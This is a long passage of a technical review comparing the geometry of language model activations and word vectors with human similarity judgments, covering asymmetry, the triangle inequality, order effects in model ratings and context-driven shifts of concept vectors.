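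In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) define a token's concept as its cell, the region of final activations where that token has the highest score. Suppose two tokens have unembedding vectors (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the final activation is (1.5, 1). The activation is closer to the first vector in both straight-line distance and cosine (0.83 against 0.55). But the scores, which are dot products, are 3 and 4, so the second token ranks higher because its vector is longer. Ma and Wolfinger show that the cells form a Laguerre diagram, which assigns each point to the center with the smallest squared distance after subtracting a weight for that center. This exactly restates how the model picks its most likely token, so it holds for every model that scores tokens by dot product.

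Their experiments also test the claim that points adjusted by these weights separate categories better than other vectors do. For animals and plants in the model Phi-2, a linear probe had an error rate of 11.1% on the adjusted points and 12.1% on whitened unembedding vectors, but the standard deviation across samples was about 5 points. In Gemma 2 2B, the whitened vectors had the lower error rate, at 8.7% against 10.8% for the adjusted points.

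Ma and Wolfinger also claim that the cells reveal hierarchy. They say that token A dominates token B if A scores higher than B at the center of B's cell. They describe this as A's cell containing B's, which can't be right, since cells do not overlap. The dominance score still identified hierarchical relations in Phi-2 with 59–88% accuracy, against about 51% for a random baseline. In the much smaller Pythia 70M, accuracy was above 90% for animals and plants but 56% for events and 45% for cognition.

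Dominance also depends on the arbitrary choice of A. In models without a separate bias for each token, one token dominates a second if the dot product of their unembedding vectors is greater than the squared length of the second's vector. The token at (0, 2) does not dominate the one at (1, 0), because their dot product is 0 and the second's squared length is 1. Changing every unembedding vector from (x, y) to (x + y, y), and every activation to match, moves the two tokens to (2, 2) and (1, 0). Their dot product is now 2, so the first token dominates the second, although the model's outputs are the same. The good results for animals and plants suggest that training leaves useful information in the original coordinates, even though the outputs do not require it.

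That information must come partly from the vectors' lengths, because the dot product is symmetric and any difference between the two directions of dominance therefore depends on length alone. This is another case of similarity plus bias. A dominant token always has the longer vector, so broader concepts should have longer vectors, but in the theory of polytopes the narrower concept has the longer vector. Both can be true because the first claim is about the raw vectors of single tokens and the second is about whitened vectors for whole categories.

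## Model vectors compared with human similarity data

A model's outputs do not determine the angles between its vectors, so researchers have to check against human data whether those angles match people's sense of similarity. The match is often good. But the tasks researchers use most with language models do not let people give judgments that are asymmetric or violate the triangle inequality, so studies that use these tasks cannot reveal either.

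### Word vectors and word associations

*Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) applied Tversky's critique to word vectors. Its human data came from free association, in which people read a cue word and give the first word that comes to mind. The strength of an association can depend on which word is the cue. For example, people often answer "beer" to "keg", but seldom "keg" to "beer".

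They compared two methods trained on the same 37,651 passages of school and college reading. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) gives each word a vector based on the documents it appears in. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. To predict an association, it estimates which topics the cue probably came from and how likely those topics are to produce the other word:

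P(w₂|w₁) = Σ P(w₂|z) P(z|w₁)

Here w₁ is the cue, w₂ is the response, and the sum runs over all topics z. The table shows how well each method predicted the most common response among 4,470 candidates.

| Measure | Median rank of the most common response | How often it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of LSA vectors | 31 | 11.5% |
| Dot product of LSA vectors | 28 | 14.2% |
| Topic model probability | 18 | 16.2% |

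Of 45,063 associated word pairs, 86% were at least ten times as strong in one direction as in the other, including every pair that people produced in only one direction, however rarely. Cosine similarity cannot predict any of these differences because it is the same in both directions. The topic model predicted the stronger direction for 79.8% of the asymmetric pairs. A much simpler rule, that people more often respond with the more common word, was right for 79.4%, and the difference was not significant.

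The two figures are so close because of how the topic model works. The probability of drawing both words from one topic does not depend on their order, so by Bayes' theorem

P(w₂|w₁) / P(w₁|w₂) = P(w₂) / P(w₁)

If "beer" is 20 times as common as "keg", the model makes "beer" 20 times as likely in response to "keg" as "keg" is in response to "beer", whatever the two words mean. On a logarithmic scale, this is symmetric similarity plus a bias for each word. The result shows that associations are asymmetric, but word frequency is enough to explain most of the asymmetry.

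Their example for the triangle inequality was "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle". People associate the first word with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. A topic model can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that "asteroid" occurs only in a space topic, "buckle" only in a clothing topic, and "belt" equally in both, and that each topic gives each of its words a probability of 0.1. The model then predicts "belt" from "asteroid" with probability 0.1 and "buckle" from "belt" with probability 0.05, but "buckle" from "asteroid" with probability 0. LSA cosines ranked "buckle" as the 41st closest word to "asteroid", ahead of "impact".

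Such false neighbors were rare. The triangle inequality forces the third cosine above zero only when the other two are both greater than about 0.7, and words in LSA were usually too far apart for this to happen. Dot products of the same vectors are not constrained in this way, so the third association could stay weak. Griffiths and colleagues therefore attributed the problem to the cosine rather than to the information in the vectors.

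*In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia, 2011) replied that an association also depends on how people choose a response. The paper's choice rule divides the cosine between cue and response by the sum of the cosines between the cue and its nearest words. This can give asymmetric results for the same reason as the softmax. In one set of vectors, "baby" was the 22nd most similar word to "stork", but "stork" was only the 9,279th most similar to "baby". With two of the three kinds of vector tested, the rule predicted the direction of asymmetry about as well as word frequency did. With LSA vectors it did no better than chance, so the choice rule is not enough by itself.

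They also doubted that associations can test the triangle inequality. If nobody answers "buckle" to "asteroid", the two words may still be somewhat similar, because people give only the words that come to mind first. When Jones and colleagues kept only the 80,212 triples in which people had produced all three associations, the third tended to be stronger where the first two were strong (r = 0.42). However, leaving out triples with a missing association removes the ones most likely to break the inequality, so the association data leave the question open.

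Newer vectors gave mixed results. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the tests with two sets of word vectors, word2vec and GloVe, using a softmax to turn dot products into probabilities. For pairs that people had produced in both directions, the asymmetries from the largest GloVe model correlated at 0.48 with the human ones, close to the topic model's 0.49. Word2vec reached only 0.20. Neither set reproduced triples like "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle", in which two strong associations go with a very weak third. Rodriguez and Merlo (2020), in *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings*, found the opposite pattern in vectors that change with the surrounding text, which violated the triangle inequality, as human associations appear to, but had asymmetries that did not match the human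 ones.

### Similarity between relations

People can also compare relations, for example when they judge whether a kitten is to a cat as a chick is to a chicken. The usual vector model represents each relation as the difference between the two words' vectors, then compares the differences by cosine. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they build concept directions from contrasting prompts and compare them by angle.

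Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, collected ratings for several thousand comparisons between word pairs. Cosines between word2vec or GloVe difference vectors matched the ratings fairly well for some relations, such as that between a soldier and a gun, but not at all for synonyms and opposites. The difference vector between two synonyms is short, and its direction may mean little.

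A second experiment tested symmetry. About 1,000 people thought about the relation in one word pair, then rated how similar the relation in a second pair was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers chose 500 comparisons at random and collected about 50 ratings for each in each order. Order made a significant difference in 77 of them, compared with about 25 expected by chance. In the clearest example, the average rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run" and 2.36 in the reverse order. People who saw "angry : smile" first may have thought that an angry person doesn't want to smile, just as an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Those who saw "exhausted : run" first may have thought that running causes exhaustion, a relation that doesn't fit "angry : smile".

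This is good evidence of asymmetry, because the comparisons were a random sample and word frequency is an unlikely explanation. It also suggests that the effect is limited, since only about one comparison in ten showed a difference beyond what chance would produce. Smaller differences could have gone undetected with 50 ratings.

For the triangle inequality, Chen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of three word pairs, such as nurse : patient, mother : baby and frog : tadpole. A nurse cares for a patient as a mother cares for a baby, and a mother is the parent of a baby as a frog is of a tadpole, but a nurse is not related to a patient as a frog is to a tadpole. Sixty people rated the analogies from 1 to 7. These are the averages across all twelve sets:

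| Analogy | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First and second pairs | nurse : patient and mother : baby | 5.44 |
| Second and third pairs | mother : baby and frog : tadpole | 5.43 |
| First and third pairs | nurse : patient and frog : tadpole | 2.99 |

If distance is 7 minus the rating, the two short distances are 1.56 and 1.57. Their sum, 3.13, is less than the direct distance of 4.01, so the triangle inequality fails. Adding a constant to every distance fixes this, as it did for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. If the constant is 1, the distances become 2.56, 2.57 and 5.01, and the inequality holds because the two short ones now add up to 5.13.

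The comparison with word vectors avoids that problem. Cosines between difference vectors did not vary significantly among the three types of analogy in either word2vec or GloVe, although people rated the third type far lower. The test used only twelve sets, so it could have missed a modest difference. Chen and colleagues concluded that better word vectors could not overcome the violations they found. This is true of asymmetry if each word has only one vector and the vectors are compared by cosine. It need not be true of a language model, whose vectors for "mother" and "baby" can change depending on whether the text is about nursing or frogs.

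### Triplets and odd ones out

More recent studies use the internal vectors of language models. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models from six families on a task in which people choose which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, the anchor. The human data covered 2,539 triplets, each with at least 17 judgments. For each layer of each model, the researchers treated the word with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor as the model's choice and counted how often it matched the majority human choice. Chance agreement is 50%. The table shows agreement at the best layer for some of the models, before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow users' instructions).

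| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenELM 450M | 82% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 79% |
| Minitron 4B | 59% | 78% |

The best models did as well as the average person, who also agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Model size mattered little, since the best pretrained model had only 450 million parameters. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favors the models, though with so many triplets the advantage is probably small.

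Agreement with human judgment varied considerably across layers. In one OpenELM model, it rose almost steadily through the first two-thirds of the network, while in the smaller Gemma 2 model it peaked twice. Anyone claiming that a model's cosines match human judgment therefore has to specify the layer.

The title refers to a case where the models and people disagreed. With "cat" as the anchor, most people chose "meow" over "rat", but every pretrained model's vectors favored "rat". A rat is the same type of thing as a cat, while a meow is associated with cats. The task was only to choose the word closer in meaning, so both answers are reasonable. Tversky's feature model could produce either answer, depending on whether it gave more weight to being an animal or to the sound a cat makes. A cosine has no such adjustable weights, so a researcher who reads it as similarity should check whether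 it tracks type or association in the model being studied.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, obtained concept vectors from descriptions instead of single words, to avoid ambiguous words such as "bat". They gave Llama 3 70B several descriptions, each paired with the word it defines, followed by a new description and an arrow. They used the activation at the arrow in the second-to-last layer as the concept's vector. With 24 example pairs, the model produced the right word for 89% of the descriptions.

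Xu and colleagues' largest comparison used more than 450,000 judgments in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. To predict each answer, they computed the similarity of all three pairs of vectors and chose the object outside the most similar pair. This method was right 52.4% of the time. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the highest possible score is 67.7% because people disagree with each other, so the vectors achieved about 56% of the possible improvement over guessing. An older set of word vectors, FastText, scored 43.5%, or about 30% of that improvement. The predictions were least accurate when people chose mainly by color or texture, which they could see in the pictures but the model had to infer from text.

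SimLex-999 is a set of 999 word pairs whose makers asked people to rate similarity and disregard association. The same method's correlation with these ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText. Its vectors can therefore separate similarity from association fairly well when the human raters are asked to do the same.

Changing the example pairs had little effect on which concepts were similar. The pattern of similarities with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern for 120. But the examples were random, while Tversky's context effects depend on choosing the other objects to make a particular feature more diagnostic.

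Xu and colleagues also predicted ratings of a single feature, such as the size of animals. For size, they subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and compared the vectors for other animals with the resulting direction. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. This result supports the assumption that a single concept can be read from a direction, but it provides little evidence about whether overall distances are meaningful.

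### How agreement can hide asymmetry

Neither study could have detected the asymmetry that Tversky described. In the odd-one-out task, all three objects have the same role, so none is the subject or referent. The triplet task has an anchor but cannot show effects of prominence either.

For example, suppose that someone chooses whether China or Laos is more similar to North Korea, the anchor, by scoring each option on its similarity to the anchor plus a bonus for prominence. China has a similarity of 5 and a bonus of 3, and Laos has a similarity of 6 and a bonus of 1, so the person chooses China, by 8 to 7. Adding North Korea's own bonus, say 1, to both scores makes them 9 and 8, which leaves the choice unchanged. Each score now includes the bonuses of both countries being compared, so it would be the same with their roles reversed. A symmetric measure can therefore reproduce every choice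 this person makes. Tversky's contrast model has the same form when the saliences of features add up, so triplet choices cannot distinguish it from a symmetric measure, however many people take part.

Such choices would reveal an asymmetry only if they formed a loop, with people choosing b over c for anchor a, c over a for anchor b, and a over b for anchor c. Neither symmetric similarity nor similarity plus bias can produce this pattern. To find a loop, researchers have to use each of the three words as the anchor and analyze the three answers together, but Linhardt and colleagues scored each triplet separately.

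A ranking of pairs by similarity cannot violate the triangle inequality either, because the pairs can always be assigned distances between 1 and 2, with more similar pairs getting smaller distances. Any two of these distances add up to at least 2, so a third can never exceed their sum. This applies to triplets and odd-one-out choices that fit a single ranking, and to the rank correlation that Xu and colleagues used for SimLex-999.

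Ratings of ordered pairs can reveal asymmetry, but an overall correlation with those ratings may still hide it. A symmetric measure could correlate above 0.99 with the ratings in both directions and miss the asymmetry entirely. This would happen if every pair of countries had an asymmetry of 0.42 points (the average Tversky found), the pair averages had a standard deviation of 4, and the measure predicted each average perfectly. SimLex-999 has only one score per pair, so it cannot show asymmetry.

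Majority votes also conceal disagreement, because a vote of 9 to 8 counts the same as one of 17 to 0. Linhardt and colleagues checked whether the cosines for the two options were further apart when people agreed more. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model. The cosines predicted the majority's choice much better than they predicted how divided people were.

The odd-one-out data are more promising for studying context effects, because the third object provides a context for the other two. But Xu and colleagues used fixed similarities to predict the answers. Context could account for some of the 15-point gap between their score and the ceiling, but so could missing information about color and texture. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test whether any fixed set of similarities can explain the human choices.

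### An asymmetric measure from the same vectors

In *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025), Zhou, Gao and colleagues kept a language model's vectors and replaced the cosine. Their measure, Word Confusion, treats two words as similar if a classifier tends to mistake one for the other. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of words, such as "red", "green" and "blue", and collect sentences that contain them.
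2. Run the sentences through the language model BERT and take the vector for each occurrence of a chosen word.
3. Train a linear classifier to identify the word from its vector.
4. Give the classifier the vector for another word, such as "burgundy". The probability it assigns to "red" is the similarity of burgundy to red.

The two directions can differ because a word's vector and the classifier's weights for that word are not the same. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (2, 0) and the vector for "animal" is (1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71 in either order. Let the classifier's weights be (1, −1) for "cat" and (0.5, 1) for "animal". The "cat" vector then scores 2 as "cat" and 1 as "animal", and the "animal" vector scores 0 as "cat" and 1.5 as "animal", so the classifier identifies both words correctly. After it maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 and rescales the values to add up to 1,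 it gives "animal" a probability of 0.45 for the "cat" vector, but gives "cat" only 0.38 for the "animal" vector.

Zhou and colleagues compared the measure with cosine on three sets of human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Ratings | Cosine | Word Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| MEN (relatedness) | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| WordSim353 (association) | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| SimLex (similarity) | 0.39 | 0.44 |

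All three sets have one score per pair, so these gains are not evidence that the asymmetry is human-like. More likely, the classifier did better because it was trained to tell apart the words in each test and could give more weight to the useful dimensions, while the cosine used the vectors as they were. A few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate cosines in models like BERT, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try standard corrections for this.

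Their only evidence about direction is one example, in which the measure gives a lower probability of mistaking "animal" for "cat" than of mistaking "cat" for "animal". This fits the intuition that a cat is more like an animal than an animal is like a cat. They did not test directions against human data. A test could use the free association norms, but it would have to control for word frequency, which alone predicts about four in five of the asymmetries in those norms.

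The set of words also affects the result. Adding "maroon" to the colors would take some of burgundy's probability away from "red". A researcher can therefore choose the words to specify the respect in which to compare things. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on French words for the people and for the state, and applied them to the word "révolution" in parliamentary speeches. The classifiers mostly grouped the word's vectors with the people in 1789, but the association with the state had become common by 1793.

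The same vectors can yield both a symmetric and an asymmetric measure, so asymmetric human judgments are evidence against the cosine but do not show that the vectors are wrong. Similarly, an asymmetry in Word Confusion may come from the classifier's training rather than from any comparison that BERT makes. The classifier is a set of linear probes, one per word, so it relies on the reading assumption, not the similarity assumption.

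## Similarity judgments elicited from language models

The cosine between two vectors is symmetric by definition, but a language model's similarity judgments may depend on the order in which the items are presented. Researchers can test this by asking a model how similar two things are, then swapping the two and asking again, much as Tversky did with students. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) recommends similarity judgments as a way to study how models represent things. The method is especially useful for commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. But it works only if a model's answers are a good guide to its activations, and an order effect in the answers is easy to misinterpret.

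### The country pairs again

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, gave Tversky's 21 pairs of countries to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. The models rated each pair from 0 to 20 in both orders. The researchers tested each model with three wordings and at four temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token), for 96 settings in all. One wording, "assess the degree to which A is similar to B", closely followed the original study. The others were "is A similar to B" and "how similar are A and B".

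A setting counted as human-like if it met two conditions. Ratings had to be significantly higher with the less prominent country first, on a one-sided test at the 5% level. And when one prompt asked for both orders, the two ratings had to be the same or differ by no more than chance. Uprety and colleagues report that nine settings met both conditions, but their table lists only eight:

| Model | Wording | Temperature | p-value |
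|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "is A similar to B" | 0.001 and 0.5 | 0.022 and 0.018 |
| Llama 2 13B | "degree to which" | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.036 and 0.034 |
| GPT-4 | "degree to which" | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Mistral 7B | "how similar are" | 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.024 and 0.046 |
| Llama 2 70B | "how similar are" | 0.5 | 0.017 |

If order had no effect on any model, about five of the 96 settings would still pass the one-sided test by chance. If the settings were independent, nine or more would pass about one time in twenty. But they all used the same 21 pairs, and many differed only in temperature, so false positives would tend to come in groups, which makes a total of nine less surprising. More than nine settings may have passed the one-sided test, since the count leaves out any that passed it but failed the other condition. But no p-value in the table comes close to 0.0005, the level that a standard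 correction for 96 tests would require.

The pattern of results does not fit Tversky's theory well either. Three of the eight settings used "how similar are A and B", which makes neither country the subject, so Tversky would have expected no asymmetry. GPT-4 met the conditions with the wording closest to the original, but at only one of four temperatures. Uprety and colleagues concluded that the models mostly show no significant asymmetry, and that GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B match people in certain settings. The data support the first conclusion much better than the second.

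When both orders appeared in one prompt, GPT-4 and the two Llama 3 models gave identical ratings for every pair, in every wording and at every temperature. Uprety and colleagues counted this as human-like because they assumed that most people would also give the same rating twice. Aguilar and Medin's experiments suggest otherwise, since an asymmetry appeared only when each person rated the two orders one after the other. Identical ratings are also weak evidence that the model compares the countries symmetrically, because the first rating is already in its context when it generates the second, and it can copy it.

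As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. All the evidence on the country pairs comes from models that are now several generations old.

### Context effects in models' ratings

There also seems to be no published test of Tversky's diagnosticity effect on language models that work with text. The closest work uses images. In *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Del Sordo, Daggett and colleagues (2026) showed people and three chatbots sets of three tissue images and asked them to pick the image least like the others. Some sets showed a single disease, while others mixed diseases or types of tissue. Researchers can use the database to check whether the range of images changes people's and chatbots' judgments in the same way.

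An easy test with text would be to ask a model to rate how similar Austria is to Sweden and to Hungary, once with Poland also on the list and once with Norway. Because the model would rate the countries rather than choose one, substitution could not explain a difference in ratings between the two lists.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, found a different context effect in ratings of numbers. Two numbers can be alike in value or in their digits. For instance, 100 and 200 are far apart in value but differ in only one digit. The researchers had six models rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then tried to predict the ratings from two distances: the difference in value on a roughly logarithmic scale, and the number of digits one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the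 other. Some prompts also used the programming terms "int" and "str" to label the numbers as integers or as strings of text. The table gives the share of variance in the ratings that each distance explained, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Both distances | Value alone | Digits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Labeled as integers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Labeled as strings | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

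The labels shifted the weight between value and digits, so no single fixed distance between numbers can reproduce all three sets of ratings. This resembles the spatial models in which context changes the weights of dimensions. It differs slightly from Tversky's claim, because the label specifies in what respect to compare the numbers, whereas in his account the other objects presented shift the weights without any instruction.

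Marjieh and colleagues could also have used the same data to test symmetry. Each model rated all the pairs in both orders, about a million ratings in total, but the researchers averaged the ratings across the two orders before analyzing them.

### Comparing answers with activations

The most thorough comparison of models' answers with their own activations is by Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns, and collected more than 17.5 million trials from two tasks:

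- In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates, and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue appeared in 313 trials with different candidates, so that it met every other noun exactly once.
- In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five associated words. The researchers ran this 126 times per cue.

The researchers recorded the answers in a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response, and gave less weight to responses that were common for all cues. They measured the similarity of two cues by the cosine between their rows, so cues that led to similar responses counted as similar. For the activations, they put each noun into several kinds of text, took its vector at every layer, subtracted the average vector of all the nouns and computed cosines again.

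A row of responses and an activation have different lengths, and their entries mean different things, so they cannot be compared directly. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing only the similarities between items. Suppose the cosines between activations are 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.2 for dog and car, and 0.1 for cat and car, while the similarities from the responses are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 for the same pairs. The correlation between the two lists is 0.95, so the two spaces arrange these words similarly, although car is closer to dog in the activations and closer to cat in the responses. Neuroscientists introduced the method to compare brain activity with behavior and computer models.

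Schiekiera and colleagues used 500,000 pairs of nouns. These are the correlations with a model's activations, averaged over all models, layers and kinds of text:

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
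| BERT vectors | 0.11 |

Forced choices predicted activations much better than free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the candidate lists, which limit all forced choices to the same 5,000 words. Free associations are spread over a far larger vocabulary, so two cues seldom share many of them.

Even so, a correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation unexplained. On average, only about one of a word's five nearest neighbors in the activations was also among its five nearest in the forced choices. Some of the gap must be noise, because picking two words out of 16 is a coarse measurement. The result also varied widely, from 0.08 for Qwen 2.5 7B with vectors averaged over ordinary sentences to 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with vectors taken from the task's own instructions. A researcher who wants to infer activations from answers therefore has to specify which activations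 they mean.

The other models' activations matched a model's activations better than its own answers did. Much of the information in the answers may therefore be common to all language models. To measure what the answers add, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the cosines between the model's activations for held-out nouns. FastText, BERT and the other models' activations together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the model's forced choices raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding its free associations raised it by 0.2. The gain from forced choices fell to 0.4 points when the researchers did not subtract the average vector before computing the cosines.

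Forced choices do contain a lot of information about the particular model. A classifier given only one cue's similarities to 1,000 others, derived from a model's choices, identified which of the eight models had made them 99.96% of the time. With free associations it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of what distinguishes one model's choices from another's thus seems to add little when predicting its cosines. These differences could come from how each model picks its answers, or from information in the activations that cosines don't capture.

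### How the same choices could test symmetry

The table of responses can be asymmetric. Suppose that a model picks "beer" and "barrel" for the cue "keg", but picks "barrel" and "wine", and not "keg", for the cue "beer". With columns for keg, beer, barrel and wine, the two rows are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Their cosine is 0.5 in either order, so the asymmetry is lost. Schiekiera and colleagues converted the responses to cosines before every comparison, and the cosines between activations are also symmetric. Their correlations therefore cannot show whether the models' choices are symmetric.

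The published original choices could show whether the similarity judgments are asymmetric. Counting the pairs in which one word as the cue leads to the choice of the other, but not the reverse, would not be enough, because each direction appeared in a single trial with different alternatives. "Keg" might be passed over for a strong alternative that was absent when "beer" was a candidate. Some words are also popular answers to almost any cue, which is the kind of bias Nosofsky had in mind.

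A better test would compare two models of how the choices come about. Give each word i two short vectors, xᵢ and yᵢ, and a number cᵢ for its popularity as an answer. The score of candidate j for cue i is then one of the following:

- Symmetric: xᵢ·yⱼ + xⱼ·yᵢ + cⱼ
- Directional: xᵢ·yⱼ + cⱼ

Swapping the cue and the candidate changes only the popularity term in the symmetric version, but it can change the whole score in the directional version. Both versions have the same number of parameters. A softmax over the 16 candidates accounts for the other candidates in each trial. Researchers would fit both versions to most of the trials and use them to predict the rest. If the directional version predicted better, the choices would contain an asymmetry that neither popularity nor the other candidates explain.

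### Why an order effect does not reveal asymmetric vectors

Suppose a future model reliably rated North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Those ratings wouldn't show that the model stores the two countries asymmetrically, or that cosine is the wrong way to compare their vectors, because the model does a lot of computation between any stored vector and its answer.

Swapping the two countries in the prompt changes both countries' activation vectors. A next-token model computes each vector only from the text up to that point, so only the second country's vector can include information about the other country.

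In a simple example, the vectors for two words on their own are a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 2), and whichever word comes second has half of the first word's vector added to it. The model then compares the two by their dot product:

- With a first, b becomes (2, 2), and the dot product with (2, 0) is 4.
- With b first, a becomes (2.5, 1), and the dot product with (1, 2) is 4.5.

The order of the words changes the score, even though the rule for comparing vectors is symmetric and each word starts with a single fixed vector. The score is another case of similarity plus bias, because it adds half the squared length of whichever vector comes first to the dot product of a and b. The difference between the two orders therefore comes entirely from the lengths of the original vectors.

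A model can add further biases when it turns the comparison into an answer. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, asked seven models to score the similarity of nearly identical documents from 0 to 100. When the documents differed by a negation, 78% of GPT-4o's scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76, the boundaries between the bands in the scoring instructions. Clustering like this could hide a small internal asymmetry or turn it into a jump of 25 points.

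A model that always gives the same answer can look either perfectly symmetric or extremely sensitive to order, depending on the question. If it rates every pair of countries 15, its ratings are symmetric. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes the opposite case. Models answered yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences, and one version of Qwen said yes to essentially every item. Because "yes" favored whichever sentence came first, swapping the sentences seemed to reverse the model's preference every time.

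Other models prefer an option because of its position. *OSCAR* (2026), which studies models that judge which of two responses is better, reports that one judge chose the first response more than 99% of the time when shown each pair in both orders. Strong models are less prone to this when a question has a correct answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong answer right, on only 0.5–6.2% of questions for frontier models, compared with 25–30% for small models. The small models' changes went equally in both directions, which points to randomness rather than a preferred position. Researchers should therefore repeat the same order several times to see how much the answers vary before they attribute a difference to the change in order.

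A general position bias can also be mistaken for a more specific effect. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes had a concentration closer to a target, such as 685 or 791 parts per million for a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the number with similar digits 37% of the time for three-digit numbers and 47% for five-digit numbers, and the order of the options sometimes mattered. Marjieh and colleagues argued that a general preference for one position could not explain the effect of order, because the results differed between short and long numbers. But a fixed preference has a larger effect when the model is less certain. Suppose the evidence for the right answer is worth 3 points, being listed first adds 1 point, being listed second subtracts 1, and a logistic curve converts the total into a probability. The model is then right 98% of the time when the correct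 option comes first and 88% when it comes second. With the same preference but evidence worth only 1 point, the figures are 88% and 50%.

A model's answers can also fail to reflect what its activations contain. Linhardt and colleagues answered triplet questions using cosines, then put the same questions to their instruction-tuned models. For Llama 3.2 1B, cosines at the best layer agreed with the human majority on 80% of triplets, but the model's written answers agreed on only 48%, about chance. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 82% and 83%. In small models, then, answers that differ from people's are weak evidence that the vectors differ from human judgment too.

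Asking a model to rate difference as well as similarity would help separate a real asymmetry from a response bias. A model with the asymmetry that Tversky reported should give higher similarity ratings when North Korea comes first and higher difference ratings when China comes first. A model that merely tends to give higher numbers when North Korea comes first would give higher ratings of both kinds in that order.

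Researchers with access to the activations can also look for the comparison before the model answers. Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating. One probe's output correlated 0.92 with the distance in value between the two numbers, and another's correlated 0.65 with the distance in digits. The activation contained information about both kinds of similarity, which the model combined into one rating. A similar probe, applied to the country pairs in both orders, could show whether an asymmetry is present before the model chooses a number.

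## How context moves concepts inside language models

A language model computes a new activation for a word each time the word occurs, so the cosine between two words' activations can differ from one text to another. Human similarity judgments also change with context. For example, students rated black and white as more alike after the comparison included red. But a context can move every word's activation far without changing which words are closest to each other, so to compare models with people, researchers have to measure how words move relative to one another.

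### Shifts, reweighting and rearrangement

Suppose that one dimension stands for how wild an animal is and another for how much it resembles a mammal. Chicken is at (2, 0), eagle at (4, 0) and cow at (2, 3), so chicken is closer to eagle than to cow. A new context could change the picture in three ways:

- In a shared shift, every word moves by the same vector.
- In reweighting, a dimension stretches or shrinks for all words.
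- In a rearrangement, words move separately, and some get new neighbors.

| Change | Distance from chicken to eagle | Distance from chicken to cow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Shared shift: add (0, 4) to every word | 2 | 3 |
| Reweighting: double the wildness | 4 | 3 |
| Rearrangement: move only cow, to (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Only reweighting and rearrangement can change the order of these distances. A shared shift, however, also changes cosines. Adding (0, 4) to every word lowers the cosine of chicken and eagle from 1 to 0.95 and raises that of chicken and cow from 0.55 to 0.98, which makes cow look closer to chicken than eagle does. Researchers can cancel any shared shift by subtracting the average vector of all the words in each context.

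Reweighting and rearrangement are hard to tell apart when a study tests only a few words. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a matrix that stretches and mixes those dimensions can move a few words to almost any new positions. A claim of reweighting is informative only if weights estimated from some words also predict how other words move.

### Displacements in 23 models

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context moves words in 23 models from six families. All were base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept:" and then the word. Five other prompts directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of word w in context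 τ is

φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, τ₀)

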